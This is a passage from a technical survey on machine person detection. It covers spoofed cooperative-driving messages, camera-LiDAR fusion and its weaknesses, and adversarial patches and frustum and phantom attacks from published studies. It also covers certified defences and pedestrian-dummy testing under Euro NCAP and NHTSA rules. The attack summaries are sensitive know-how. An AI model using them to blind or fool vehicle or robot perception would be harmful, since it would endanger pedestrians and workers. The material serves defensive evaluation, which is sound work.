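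The rule also applies to messages that arrive. The automated car in the simulation by Bapp and colleagues would have braked if it had not received a false agreement. Collective perception messages can also mark an area as free of objects, and Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues point out that an attacker could mark an area where somebody is standing. A receiver cannot check such a report until it has its own view of the area. Under the rule, it would ignore the report when choosing its speed. A false message could then no longer prevent a car from braking, although some of the expected efficiency of cooperative driving would be lost.

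The drawback is that anyone who can send an accepted message can slow the machine down. Even a car that recognises that a message contradicts its sensors may be vulnerable. Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues give an example in which an attacker reports phantom vehicles and a sudden stop ahead. The reports conflict with the car's sensor data, and this conflict makes the car switch to a fail-safe mode, as the attacker intended.

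A car can limit the harm from a false message by slowing down instead of making an emergency stop. Suppose it receives a message that a pedestrian is behind a parked lorry, and its sensors can't see that spot until the car is 12 metres away. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop within 12 metres from about 34 km/h. If it slows from 50 to 34 km/h for a 50-metre stretch, a false message delays it by about two seconds. An emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision. Once the sensors have a clear view of the reported spot in good conditions and detect nobody, the car can return to a speed that is safe given what they can see.

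In a warehouse, forgetfulness will cause more nuisance stops than attacks will. If somebody leaves a tag on a shelf beside an aisle that robots use 40 times an hour, and each robot stops for 15 seconds, the site loses ten minutes of robot time every hour. Staff will soon want the robots to ignore tags that haven't moved for a while, but that would include the tag of a worker who has collapsed. A better response is to let the robots pass slowly and send someone to look for the tag.

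## Combining sensors that can be deceived together

Machines combine sensors because any one signal can be wrong, and guarding against deliberate deception was an early reason for doing so. *Fusion of ultrasonic and infrared signatures for personnel detection* (Carroll, Meng and Cadwallender, 1992) describes a mobile robot that detected people with infrared sensors. Radiators, steam pipes, windows and deliberately placed decoys could all set off false alarms, so the researchers added ultrasound. They tried two ways of classifying an object from both signals, a statistical classifier that used features such as echo strength, heat received and distance, and a small neural network.

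An ultrasonic sensor measures distance, which makes it harder to deceive an infrared sensor used with it. The heat a sensor receives from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so a lamp 2 metres away can deliver as much heat as a person 6 metres away while emitting only a ninth as much. An infrared sensor alone can't tell them apart. With both sensors, a decoy needs a plausible echo and the right amount of heat for its distance, though a heated mannequin could have both.

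### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software merges the results. It can project the LiDAR's three-dimensional box $b_L$ into the camera image and treat it as the same object as the camera's box $b_C$ if the two overlap enough:

$$\frac{|\text{Proj}(b_L) \cap b_C|}{|\text{Proj}(b_L) \cup b_C|} > \tau.$$

Early fusion combines the sensors' data before any detector produces a result. In one common version, the software projects each LiDAR point into the camera image and gives the point the visual features of the pixel it lands on. A single detector then searches these enriched points for people. Many current networks instead extract features from each sensor's data first and then merge them. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) counts this as early fusion too, because one network still makes the final detection from the combined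 data.

Late fusion discards weak evidence. If the camera and LiDAR detectors each give a distant pedestrian a score of 0.4, and both have a threshold of 0.5, neither passes on a detection. Early fusion might detect this pedestrian because one network uses the data from both sensors. But when one sensor's input is false, late fusion still has an unaffected result from the other, and an investigator can see in the log what each sensor reported. Early fusion mixes the false data with the good data inside the network, so there are no separate results to compare.

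*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment that attacked camera-LiDAR networks through one sensor at a time. Fusion was usually more robust than a single sensor. Early fusion was more robust than late fusion, contrary to what the argument above suggests, but the two performed about equally well after adversarial training. These deep networks had learned how to combine their inputs, so the result is only weak evidence about a late system with a fixed, readable rule.

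In the same experiments, adversarial training against attacks on one sensor often made the network less robust overall, and could weaken it against attacks on the other sensor. Training against attacks on both sensors together avoided much of this but did not make the network much more robust. A manufacturer that hardens the camera side of a fusion network therefore needs to test the LiDAR side again.

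Early fusion also depends on accurate alignment. If a knock turns a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels by half a degree relative to the LiDAR, every projected LiDAR point lands about 9 pixels from its correct position in the image. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 metres away spans only 12 or 13 pixels, so most of the LiDAR points on the pedestrian are matched with image features from the background.

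Timing errors have a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data in a recorded street scene by one second, BEVFusion, a widely used camera-LiDAR detector, placed objects in the wrong positions and missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. This is a single demonstration with a long delay, although the researchers cite attacks that slow processing by more than 8 seconds. The software could detect such a delay by checking the data's time stamps before merging it.

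### Accepting either sensor or requiring both

With late fusion, the engineer has to choose what counts as a detection. Suppose two sensors each miss $m = 5\%$ of people and raise a false alarm in $f = 1\%$ of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If a detection from either sensor is enough, the machine misses a person only when both sensors do, so it misses $m^2 = 0.25\%$ of people and raises a false alarm in $1-(1-f)^2 = 1.99\%$ of empty scenes. If the machine requires both sensors to detect a person, it misses $1-(1-m)^2 = 9.75\%$ of people and raises a false alarm in $f^2 = 0.01\%$ of empty scenes.

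| Rule | People missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.73% | 0.03% |

A warehouse robot might meet 500 people a month and pass 500 empty aisle ends. If it stops when either of its two sensors detects a person, it misses about one person a month and makes ten needless stops. If it stops only when both do, it misses 49 people a month and makes one needless stop every 20 months. Requiring both sensors therefore makes the robot less annoying but more dangerous. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to detect a person, as the robot of Pourmehr and colleagues did, makes both kinds of error rarer than with one sensor.

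These figures hold only if the errors are independent. Now add a condition that blinds both sensors in 1% of encounters, such as thick fog for a camera and a LiDAR, and keep the same error rates for the other 99%. Accepting either sensor then gives a miss rate of

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0025 \approx 1.25\%,$$

which is five times as high as before. Better sensors would hardly help. If each sensor missed only 2.5% of people in ordinary conditions, the combined rate would still be 1.06%. A third sensor that also fails in fog could never bring it below 1%. The only large improvement comes from a sensor that works in fog, or from keeping the machine out of it.

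An engineer can find such a common cause in recorded data by counting the encounters in which both sensors missed the person. In this example, each sensor misses the person in 595 of 10,000 encounters. If the errors were independent, both sensors would miss the person in about 35 encounters. Because of the common cause, the actual number would be about 125.

Common causes also increase false alarms under the stricter rule, which requires both sensors to detect a person. Suppose 0.5% of scenes without people contain a mannequin that both the camera and the LiDAR register as a person. The rule then gives false alarms in 0.51% of scenes without people instead of 0.01%, about fifty times as many.

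The choice of rule also determines whether it is easier for an attacker to hide a real person or create a phantom one, and no fixed rule for two sensors makes both hard. If the machine reports a person when either sensor detects one, an attacker can create a phantom by deceiving one sensor but has to deceive both to hide someone. If both sensors must detect a person, deceiving one is enough to hide someone, but creating a phantom requires deceiving both.

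### Attacks on one sensor that defeat the combination

A fusion network learns during training how much to rely on each sensor, rather than following a written rule, and this reliance can vary with the object and the scene. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) altered only the camera images of a camera-LiDAR detector. They could make the detector miss real objects and report false ones, even though the LiDAR data were correct.

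Cheng and colleagues extended this to six newer camera-LiDAR models, using street data from the nuScenes collection. They chose to attack the camera because it is considered the less important sensor in these models. LiDAR supplies most of the position information, and LiDAR-only detectors clearly outperform camera-only ones. If the models relied mainly on LiDAR, a false image should have done little harm.

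The researchers first measured which parts of the image each of the six models was sensitive to. Some were sensitive mainly where there were objects. Two were sensitive across the whole scene, so a printed patch on the road or a wall could prevent them from detecting pedestrians and cars near it. Such patches lowered these two models' mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. A patch attached to the target worked on all six models and lowered the target's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. The researchers also ran tests in simulation and with physical patches.

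An ordinary patch on the road caused one model, BEVFusion-PKU, to miss the objects around the patch, but did not affect another, DeepInteraction. Both models received the same LiDAR data, which still contained those objects, so the weakness comes from how a particular network combines its inputs. A buyer cannot tell which kind of network a car has from "camera and LiDAR" on a data sheet. The patch would not have affected a LiDAR-only detector, so in this case adding the camera created the weakness.

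An attacker can also target the LiDAR. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes the 2022 "frustum attack" by Hallyburton and colleagues, which defeated all eight detectors they tested, including camera-LiDAR models. The attack works because a camera's box indicates direction but not distance. The box corresponds to a region of space that widens with distance, called a frustum, and LiDAR points anywhere in that region project into the box. If a real pedestrian stands 30 metres away, false points 15 metres away in the same direction will match the camera's detection. The height check for pictures of people can help, because a figure that fills the same box at half the distance is only half as tall.

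Radar does not necessarily compensate for a disturbed camera either. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar models, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. They altered one sensor at a time, applying seven kinds of blur and one lens distortion to recorded images, and three kinds of disturbance to the radar points. Moderate camera disturbances severely degraded performance on both tasks. Disturbing the radar had much less effect, especially on object detection.

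Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the models' dependence on dense camera features and to filters that discard or down-weight doubtful radar points, rather than to radar being robust. A model whose output hardly changes when its radar data are wrong probably makes little use of accurate radar data either, so its radar can't make up for a blurred camera. Some of the blur imitates dirt on the lens, so this failure can happen without an attacker. The detector DAL, from the earlier comparison on a campus robot, had the opposite bias and failed when its LiDAR failed. Models that combine visible and thermal images can also be misled by a false thermal signal.

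### A phantom that both sensors detect

An attack on a single sensor leaves a contradiction between sensors that a better system could notice. A person-shaped object with a real surface leaves none, because the camera and the LiDAR both measure it correctly. Physical objects can also be designed to avoid detection by both sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports that in 2021 Cao and colleagues 3D-printed objects whose shape made the data from both sensors misleading, and every fusion detector they tested failed to detect them.

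*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, April 2026) examines what would happen if an attacker sent separate but matching false signals to the camera and the LiDAR. Khan and Hasan tested this on recorded data, without building the attack itself. In 400 street scenes from the KITTI collection, they inserted a picture of a pedestrian or car into the image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR scan, placing each phantom 20 to 40 metres ahead. They then ran the scenes through one pretrained system, an early-fusion pipeline built on the PointPillars detector, and counted a success if it reported the intended class at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

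| Phantom | Scenes with a successful phantom | Success rate | Mean confidence of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Car | 176 of 200 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Both | 342 of 400 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

The paper describes these confidence scores as alarmingly high, which is fair for cars, but half of the successful pedestrian phantoms scored 0.56 or less, barely above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would have removed most of them, along with any real pedestrians who had similar scores. The paper doesn't report how many real pedestrians that would be.

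A more serious problem is that Khan and Hasan report no runs in which they altered only one sensor. PointPillars was designed to find objects in LiDAR points, so a realistic cluster of points might have produced much the same result without the picture. The study therefore shows that the system accepts matching false data, but not how much the match contributed. Each successful attack also involved only a single scene, with no tracking over time and no braking.

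The inserted data were also cleaner than a real attack could produce. Khan and colleagues, whose review includes a smaller version of the experiment, note that sunlight and humidity weaken a projected image, a strong beam can saturate the camera, and car cameras have filters that block much of the infrared light. The attacker must also estimate how the car's camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other and keep both signals aligned to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds (a car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds).

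A mannequin at the kerb can also make the sensors wrongly agree that a person is there, and it requires no timing or alignment. For anyone judging a delivery robot or a slow car, staged objects like this are probably a more pressing concern than attacks that require both.

The two recent reviews agree that researchers have hardly tested coordinated attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that few attacks of any kind had been tested on systems that fuse sensors, and they list joint camera-LiDAR attacks among the under-explored threats. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 papers and found 7 on attacking fusion, several of which manipulated only one sensor. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests, and fewer covered varied weather.

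Khan and colleagues count 16 papers with defences meant for several sensors, but note that researchers often recommend fusion against a newly found attack without testing whether it works. They attribute the lack of testing partly to the expensive equipment a coordinated attack needs and the secrecy of the fusion software in commercial cars. Because that software is secret, the published results also cannot establish how vulnerable those cars are.

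### Checking sensors against one another

A consistency check tests whether a detection contradicts other information available to the machine. It may compare the detection with data from another sensor or another moment, or with the geometry of the scene. Zhang and colleagues point out that this works because most attackers cannot control a false signal precisely or keep it up for long, so the false detection tends to jump, flicker or break some physical relation.

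For a comparison of positions, the software needs to know how accurate each sensor is. If the camera and the LiDAR measure an object's direction as $\theta_C$ and $\theta_L$, with typical errors $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_L$, it can accept them as the same object when

$$|\theta_C - \theta_L| \le 3\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_L^2}.$$

With errors of 0.3° and 0.1°, the limit is about 0.95°, or half a metre at 30 metres. An attacker who misses by more than that creates two objects that don't match. The check is much weaker along the line of sight because a single camera measures distance poorly. The frustum attack exploits this weakness.

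When a system also checks detections over time, a phantom that appears in both sensors must move plausibly from one scan to the next. If the 83% success rate for phantom pedestrians applied independently to each scan, a phantom would appear in five scans in a row only 39% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because, as with missed detections, successive scans are too similar to be independent.

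The size and occlusion checks described earlier compare a detection with the geometry of the scene, but they can also reject an unusual real person.

Thermal imaging can check a LiDAR detection by measuring temperature. In the LiDAR mirror experiments, Yahia and colleagues mounted a small thermal camera on the test vehicle. Where the LiDAR had detected a phantom car, the thermal image showed the same temperature as the surrounding ground. They give example images of the check but no error rate.

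A lack of heat is better evidence that a detected pedestrian is a phantom than that a detected car is, because a real car parked all night may be as cool as the road. Yahia and colleagues mention drawbacks of thermal cameras such as low resolution, cost, calibration, and rain or dirt on the lens. Warm weather or a hot object in view can also hide a real pedestrian's heat. If the software then treated the missing heat as proof of a phantom, it would delete a real person whom the LiDAR had detected correctly.

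Yahia and colleagues raise the same objection to checking LiDAR against an ordinary camera. They propose, but have not built, a monitor that flags any object only one of the two sensors detects. In the dark, a camera naturally misses a person whom the LiDAR detects easily, and a simple version of the check would discard that person as a phantom. Ordinary disagreement is also common in daylight. For example, a reflective road sign can show up clearly in the camera image but return only a few LiDAR points.

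The way out is to weigh a missing detection by how likely the sensor was to detect a real person under the present conditions. Let $O$ be the odds that a person is at a certain spot before either sensor has looked. If the LiDAR reports a person and the camera does not, and their errors are otherwise independent, the new odds are

$$O' = O \times \frac{1-m_L}{f_L} \times \frac{m_C}{1-f_C},$$

where $m$ and $f$ are the miss and false-alarm rates of the LiDAR ($L$) and the camera ($C$).

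Suppose people stand at such a spot in 1% of scenes and both sensors have the error rates from the earlier example. A LiDAR detection alone raises the probability of a person to 49%. In daylight, the camera misses only 5% of people, so if it detects no one, the probability falls to about 5%. On a dark road, where the camera misses 90% of people, the same result carries almost no information and lowers the probability only to 47%. The planner must decide whether even 5% is too high to ignore.

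This method needs miss rates for each condition, and attackers can exploit it. If an attacker dazzles the camera, the software disregards it, and the camera no longer contradicts a LiDAR phantom. A system that disregards sensors in this way should therefore treat the loss of a sensor as a warning in itself. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability separately and adapting the fusion to it, but they offer this as a design direction rather than a tested defence.

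None of these comparisons can detect a phantom whose readings in both sensors match a real person's to within measurement noise. Detecting it requires another measurement, such as heat or breathing.

### What a certificate proves

Most defences are tested only against known attacks, so a new attack may get past them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no disturbance within a stated limit can change the result, so the limit is the first thing to check.

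One way to obtain such a proof is randomized smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and runs the detector on all of them. It reports a person if more than half of the runs do. Because a small change to the image hardly affects the mix of noisy copies, it can hardly affect the majority. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of noisy copies gives a detection, then no change smaller than

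$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed radius is 0.58. That covers a change of 0.0058 in each of 10,000 pixel values, which nobody would notice. A patterned shirt that changes 4,000 values by 0.3 each produces a change of size 19, more than thirty times the guaranteed radius, so the guarantee does not cover it.

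*COMMIT* (2024) uses smoothing to certify camera-LiDAR detectors against physical changes such as rotation. Even a small rotation moves many pixels and points at once, so a limit on how much each value can change would be of little use. The method divides the range of rotations into small steps and computes a guarantee that also covers the rotations between them. It adjusts the smoothing noise to the two kinds of sensor data. This gives lower bounds on detection and on the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Against rotation, camera-LiDAR models improved on single-sensor models by 53.23% in certified robustness.

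This is good evidence that a second sensor can help if the attacker stays within the certified range of that transformation. An attacker who inserts a new object, prints a pattern or injects LiDAR points at will is outside that range, and the coordinated phantom is outside it in both sensors at once.

The guarantee lowers accuracy because the detector has to work on noisy data. Doubling $\sigma$ doubles the radius only if $p$ stays the same, and more noise usually lowers $p$. The noise first hides people who are small in the picture or barely differ from the background. If a dark coat differs from the asphalt by 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the coat can't be reliably told apart from the asphalt in any single pixel. The detector has to average over many pixels to find it, and a distant pedestrian covers only a few. Training on noisy images reduces the loss of accuracy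 but cannot restore the contrast.

A certificate also guarantees only that the result is stable. If the smoothed detector misses the woman in the dark coat, the certificate can guarantee that it would still miss her after any small change to the image. Engineers therefore need to report how many people the detector both finds and certifies, alongside how many the ordinary detector finds without noise.

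Certification also takes a lot of computing time. To establish with 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of noisy copies give a detection, the software must run the detector almost 700 times without a miss. For a camera that takes 20 images a second, that means nearly 14,000 runs a second. Certification of this strength is practical for comparing detectors on recorded data, but a moving car would have to use far fewer runs and accept a weaker guarantee.

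## Testing with dummies and staged scenes

Recorded data can show whether software detects a person, but not whether the machine then stops in time. To find that out, testers have to put something in the machine's path, and they normally use a surrogate for a person. The results apply to real people only if the surrogate looks like a person to that machine's sensors.

### What a surrogate has to copy

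A test dummy is meant to deceive the sensor, so the levels of deception from the radio-sensing research apply to it too. A good dummy matches a human at the measurement level, closely enough that its outline, echo and temperature should fall within the range that real people of its size produce. If a dummy only makes the current detector output "person", it matches at the inference level, and the next software version may treat it differently.

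| Sensor | What the surrogate must copy | How a poor surrogate misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Outline, clothing, swinging arms and legs | Stiff legs make it look like a mannequin |
| LiDAR | Shape, and how strongly the surface reflects near-infrared light | Cloth that looks black to the eye can be bright to a laser |
| Radar | Strength of the echo, speeds of the limbs | Bare foam returns too weak an echo, a metal frame too strong a one |
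| Thermal camera | Separate temperatures for face, hands and clothing | An unheated dummy blends in, an evenly heated one stands out too well |
| Vital-sign sensing | Chest movement of a few millimetres with a natural rhythm | A perfectly regular movement is too easy to find |
| Phone receiver | A transmitter close to a body | Without a body to absorb it, the signal is too strong |

Car tests usually use dummies that follow ISO 19206-2, an international standard for the shape, movement and reflective properties of pedestrian targets. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for consumers, still refers to the 2018 edition in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), issued in July.

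An unheated dummy can be a fair test for a colour camera but an unfair one for a thermal camera. After an hour outside on a cool night, the dummy is no warmer than its surroundings. A colour camera can detect it in the headlamps, but a thermal camera may miss it and lose marks even though there was no body heat to detect. On a sunny afternoon, a dark jacket on the dummy may become hotter than a person, which can make the dummy too easy for the thermal camera to detect.

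Heating the whole dummy to 33 °C makes the test too easy for a thermal camera. The outside of a winter coat is only slightly warmer than the air, so a person wearing one often appears as a bright face and hands with a faint body between them. Euro NCAP allows tests at air temperatures from 5 to 40 °C, a range that makes little difference to a colour camera but could change the result for a thermal one.

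A car can also pass because its developers have tuned it to the dummy. They know which dummy the laboratory uses and can drive towards the same model thousands of times. The detector may then learn to recognise that dummy's jacket, its mechanical gait or the low platform that carries it. If the detector finds 99% of dummies at the necessary distance but only 90% of real pedestrians, a track test can't distinguish it from one that finds 99% of both.

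Engineers can safely check whether a dummy is easier to detect than real people. They park the car, have volunteers of different builds and in different clothes walk the dummy's route, and record the greatest distance at which the detector finds each one. If it finds the dummy from farther away than almost all the volunteers, passing the track test is weak evidence of how the car would respond to people.

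Simulation can leave out the person's appearance. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models a Euro NCAP crossing test with the pedestrian as a moving point inside a circle of half a metre radius. The car's sensor detected everything within 20 metres across a 120° sector. At 15 m/s, the car hit the pedestrian unless it had received a radio warning. With the braking figures used earlier for cars, stopping from that speed takes about 26 metres, so the collision follows almost directly from the chosen 20-metre range. Such a simulation is useful for comparing braking rules, but it doesn't test person detection.

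### An adult crosses in front of a car

In one of Euro NCAP's night tests, an adult dummy walks into the road from the near side while a car approaches at 40 km/h.

The laboratory first fits the car with new tyres of the original type, adds ballast, and sets any adjustable braking sensitivity to its middle setting. The track must be dry and offer good grip. No rain may fall, visibility must exceed one kilometre, and the wind must stay below 10 m/s. Except for lighting columns, nothing that could disturb the sensors may be within 5 metres of the car's path. At night the car uses low beams, and the laboratory sets the street lighting to a prescribed level.

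The dummy moves at 5 km/h at right angles to the car's path. The laboratory times the run so that, if the car did not react, the middle of its front would strike the dummy. Four seconds before that moment, the car is 44 metres away and the dummy is 5.6 metres from the point of impact.

The car needs about 16 metres to stop, so it has to detect the danger at least 1.4 seconds before the collision. The dummy is then 2 metres from the point of impact, which is still about 1.1 metres outside the path of a car 1.8 metres wide. The car therefore has to predict that the dummy will keep walking, because it would hit the dummy if it braked only for people already in the lane.

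Instruments record position to within 3 centimetres and speed to within 0.1 km/h, at least 100 times a second. If the front of the car reaches an imaginary box around the dummy, the car's speed at that moment is the impact speed.

Before the tests, the manufacturer predicts a colour for every combination of car speed and point of impact. Each colour stands for a range of impact speeds. In Euro NCAP's example of a car approaching a stationary motorcyclist at 60 km/h, green means no collision, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, and red an impact above 30 km/h. The laboratory then checks a random selection of the predictions with a tolerance of 2 km/h, so an impact at 1 km/h still confirms a green prediction. If a run contradicts the prediction, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and both must match the prediction.

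A car with an orange prediction can confirm it even by hitting the target at 15 km/h, although it earns a lower score than a car that stops. Choosing the runs at random makes it harder to prepare for particular ones, but few are tested. For the night crossing, the laboratory drives only five of the 30 combinations of six car speeds and five points of impact.

The other pedestrian tests vary the route:

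| Scenario | Dummy's speed | Car's speed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks from the near side, day and night | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 1.25 |
| Adult runs from the far side, day and night | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 1.25 |
| Child runs out from behind parked cars, day and night | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 2.5 |
| Adult walks ahead of the car, day and night | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h for braking, 50–80 km/h for warnings | 2.5 |
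| Adult crosses while the car turns | 5 km/h | 10–25 km/h | 2.5 |

A tenth of these points depends on Euro NCAP's robustness layers, which make a standard test harder. *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) covers changes in the dummy's speed, clutter, obstructions and glare. In one variant, the adult dummy from the near side moves at 8 km/h instead of 5, and without braking the car would hit it a quarter of the way across the car's front. If the car is travelling at 40 km/h, the dummy is 2.7 metres outside its path when the car has to react, compared with 1.5 metres at the normal walking speed. A system that relies on the normal speed would brake too late. For conditions that affect perception, manufacturers must also supply data from real driving showing that the system can still detect and classify objects.

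The clean track makes results repeatable, but it leaves out rain, fog and crowds. Euro NCAP also forbids background silhouettes that resemble the dummy. That is sensible for measuring how a car brakes for one pedestrian, but the runs can't show whether it would also brake for a poster or a shop mannequin.

### A US rule that requires the car to stop

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) took a stricter approach by requiring automatic braking for pedestrians on new light vehicles. Its *Final Rule Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Light Vehicles* set out this requirement in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, Congress ordered minimum standards for crash avoidance technology in 2021, and NHTSA adopted the rule in May 2024.

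Euro NCAP can give a car credit for slowing down before it hits the dummy, while the US rule requires the car to avoid the collision in the standard tests. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* puts the upper speed for pedestrian braking at 45.3 mph (73 km/h). Under the earlier assumptions, a car needs 44 metres to stop from that speed, and low beams may not light a dark coat much beyond that distance.

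In November 2024, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) corrected an error in the rule's scenario where a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for complying with its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as already made, but the text describes a proposal open for comment for 60 days. The agency cites preliminary tests of 2025 models that found difficulties at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell from it how far the cars fall short.

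NHTSA also fears that manufacturers will be unable to certify some vehicles in time and will therefore be barred from selling them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. The group finds the delay especially odd because the same department is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. According to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025), the agency also put off updated consumer ratings that include pedestrian braking until the 2027 model year, after carmakers complained that it had not published test procedures.

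Phantom detections get less attention in these tests than missed pedestrians. The US rule has two tests for needless braking, one with a steel plate on the road and one with a gap between parked cars, but neither includes anything shaped like a person. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle ahead, sometimes to a standstill in a traffic lane. Truckers have also said that shadows from overpasses and guardrails on bends trigger needless braking. NHTSA has asked for data on false activations in its proposal.

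### Reflective clothing

Road workers and ambulance crews wear reflective strips to help drivers notice them, so a dummy in ordinary clothes doesn't represent them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, tested the effect of reflective clothing in a study published in 2025. Three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, each drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) at night towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in plain black, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips on its body and limbs.

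The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru avoided it in all but one run. These percentages combine the results for all the outfits. Comparing the outfits showed that reflective material unexpectedly made the Honda and the Mazda less likely to slow down, although it makes a person easier for a human driver to notice.

One plausible explanation is that the strips reflect so much headlamp light that the camera records a few bright bars instead of a human outline. The track tests could not confirm this, because they measured only what the cars did. The Subaru detects pedestrians with a pair of cameras, so the problem is evidently not inherent in cameras. Three models are too few to show how common the problem is, but a manufacturer could easily add a reflective vest to its own tests. The result matters for worksites that issue such vests to protect people from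 machines.

### Children left in parked cars

Euro NCAP also rewards cars that detect a child left inside. Its *CPD Test and Assessment Protocol* (2024) distinguishes two methods of child presence detection (CPD). Direct sensing detects heartbeat, breathing, movement or another sign of life. Indirect sensing infers that a child may be present from evidence such as an opened door or pressure on a seat, so it can't tell a child from a shopping bag. Only direct sensing has earned points since 2025, and the current protocol, *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring*, keeps the 2024 definition of direct sensing.

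The change coincided with a rise in better sensors. The share of rated cars with direct sensing rose from 12% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, when 113 cars were rated, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CPD Systems in Euro NCAP Vehicles*.

Euro NCAP's *CPD Evaluation* (2025) sets out an assessment of child presence detection that combines evidence from the manufacturer with laboratory checks of the sensing and the warnings. It covers children whom an adult has left in the car and children who have climbed in alone. The dummy used in the checks has to show a sign of life, because a good sensor would correctly ignore a plain doll. A plain doll is still useful for measuring false alarms.

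Certified dummies for testing child presence detection (CPD) are recent. Awan (2025), in *Newborn dummy from 4activeOD becomes first certified under Euro NCAP CPD*, reported the first certification in August 2025. By 2026, certified dummies represented children from newborns to six-year-olds, according to the manufacturer's own announcement, 4activeSystems' *All CPD Dummies Now Officially Euro NCAP Certified* (2026). Before then, laboratories had no certified dummies for the older children.

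### A breathing phantom for radar

In radar research, a phantom is a device that imitates a body, not a falsely detected person. Earlier breathing phantoms typically imitated one person and moved at a fixed rate. Eder, Zagoury and colleagues built one that reproduces chest signals recorded from real people and can imitate three people at once (*Robust Phantom-Assisted Framework for Multi-Person Localization and Vital Signs Monitoring*, 2025).

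The recordings show how the electrical resistance of the chest changed as its volume changed. A small computer reads a recording from a memory card and converts it to a voltage, and an amplifier uses that voltage to drive a vibrating metal plate. On radar, the plate's movement looks like that of a chest. Recordings of rapid breathing, pauses in breathing or an irregular heartbeat would let testers cover conditions they could hardly ask a volunteer to produce.

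Eder and colleagues used the phantom to settle the design of their software before they tried it on people. In the three-person experiments, a radar at 76 to 81 GHz monitored nine simulated and nine real subjects, in groups of three, for two minutes each. The table gives the average share of heart-rate estimates within two beats a minute of the reference:

| Method | Phantom | People |
|---|---|---|
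| Strongest frequency | 83% | 58% |
| Strongest frequency, with smoothing | 77% | 70% |
| Phase regression | 82% | 62% |
| Phase regression, with smoothing | 78% | 72% |
| Eder and colleagues' method | 88% | 87% |

The simplest method came within five percentage points of the best one on the phantom but was 29 points behind it on people. Smoothing, which averages recent estimates and narrows the search around them, made both older methods clearly better on people but worse on the phantom, so an engineer who had only the phantom results would have removed it.

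Some of this difference comes from the set-up. The plates were 80 to 85 centimetres from the radar, while the volunteers sat 1.3 to 1.8 metres away at different angles. Eder and colleagues acknowledge that the phantom's signals contain unusually clear traces of breathing and heartbeat, which helps every method. Their own method still worked well on people, so the phantom was useful as a step before human trials, but it was less reliable for ranking competing methods.

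The heart-rate comparison also gave every method the subjects' correct positions, so it doesn't measure whether the radar would have detected them. A separate location test is closer to a test of person detection. In the phantom trial shown in the paper, the table under the plates returned such strong echoes that five established methods misplaced or missed phantoms. The new method found all three phantoms, with an angular error below 3 degrees. It searches for movement at the rates of breathing and heartbeat, which the table doesn't produce.

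Testers can also imitate a person without the moving plate. Nallabolu and colleagues propose using their device, which imitates people to a radar, for testing. Radar software that recognises human activities needs many recordings to learn from, and recruiting enough volunteers is difficult. Commercial emulators are bulky, expensive and designed for car radar. An electronic emulator can repeat the same walk or breath exactly against many backgrounds. But its echo comes from an antenna instead of a body, so it can't show whether a radar would pick up the weaker reflection from someone lying curled up or facing away.

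### Test pieces for factory robots

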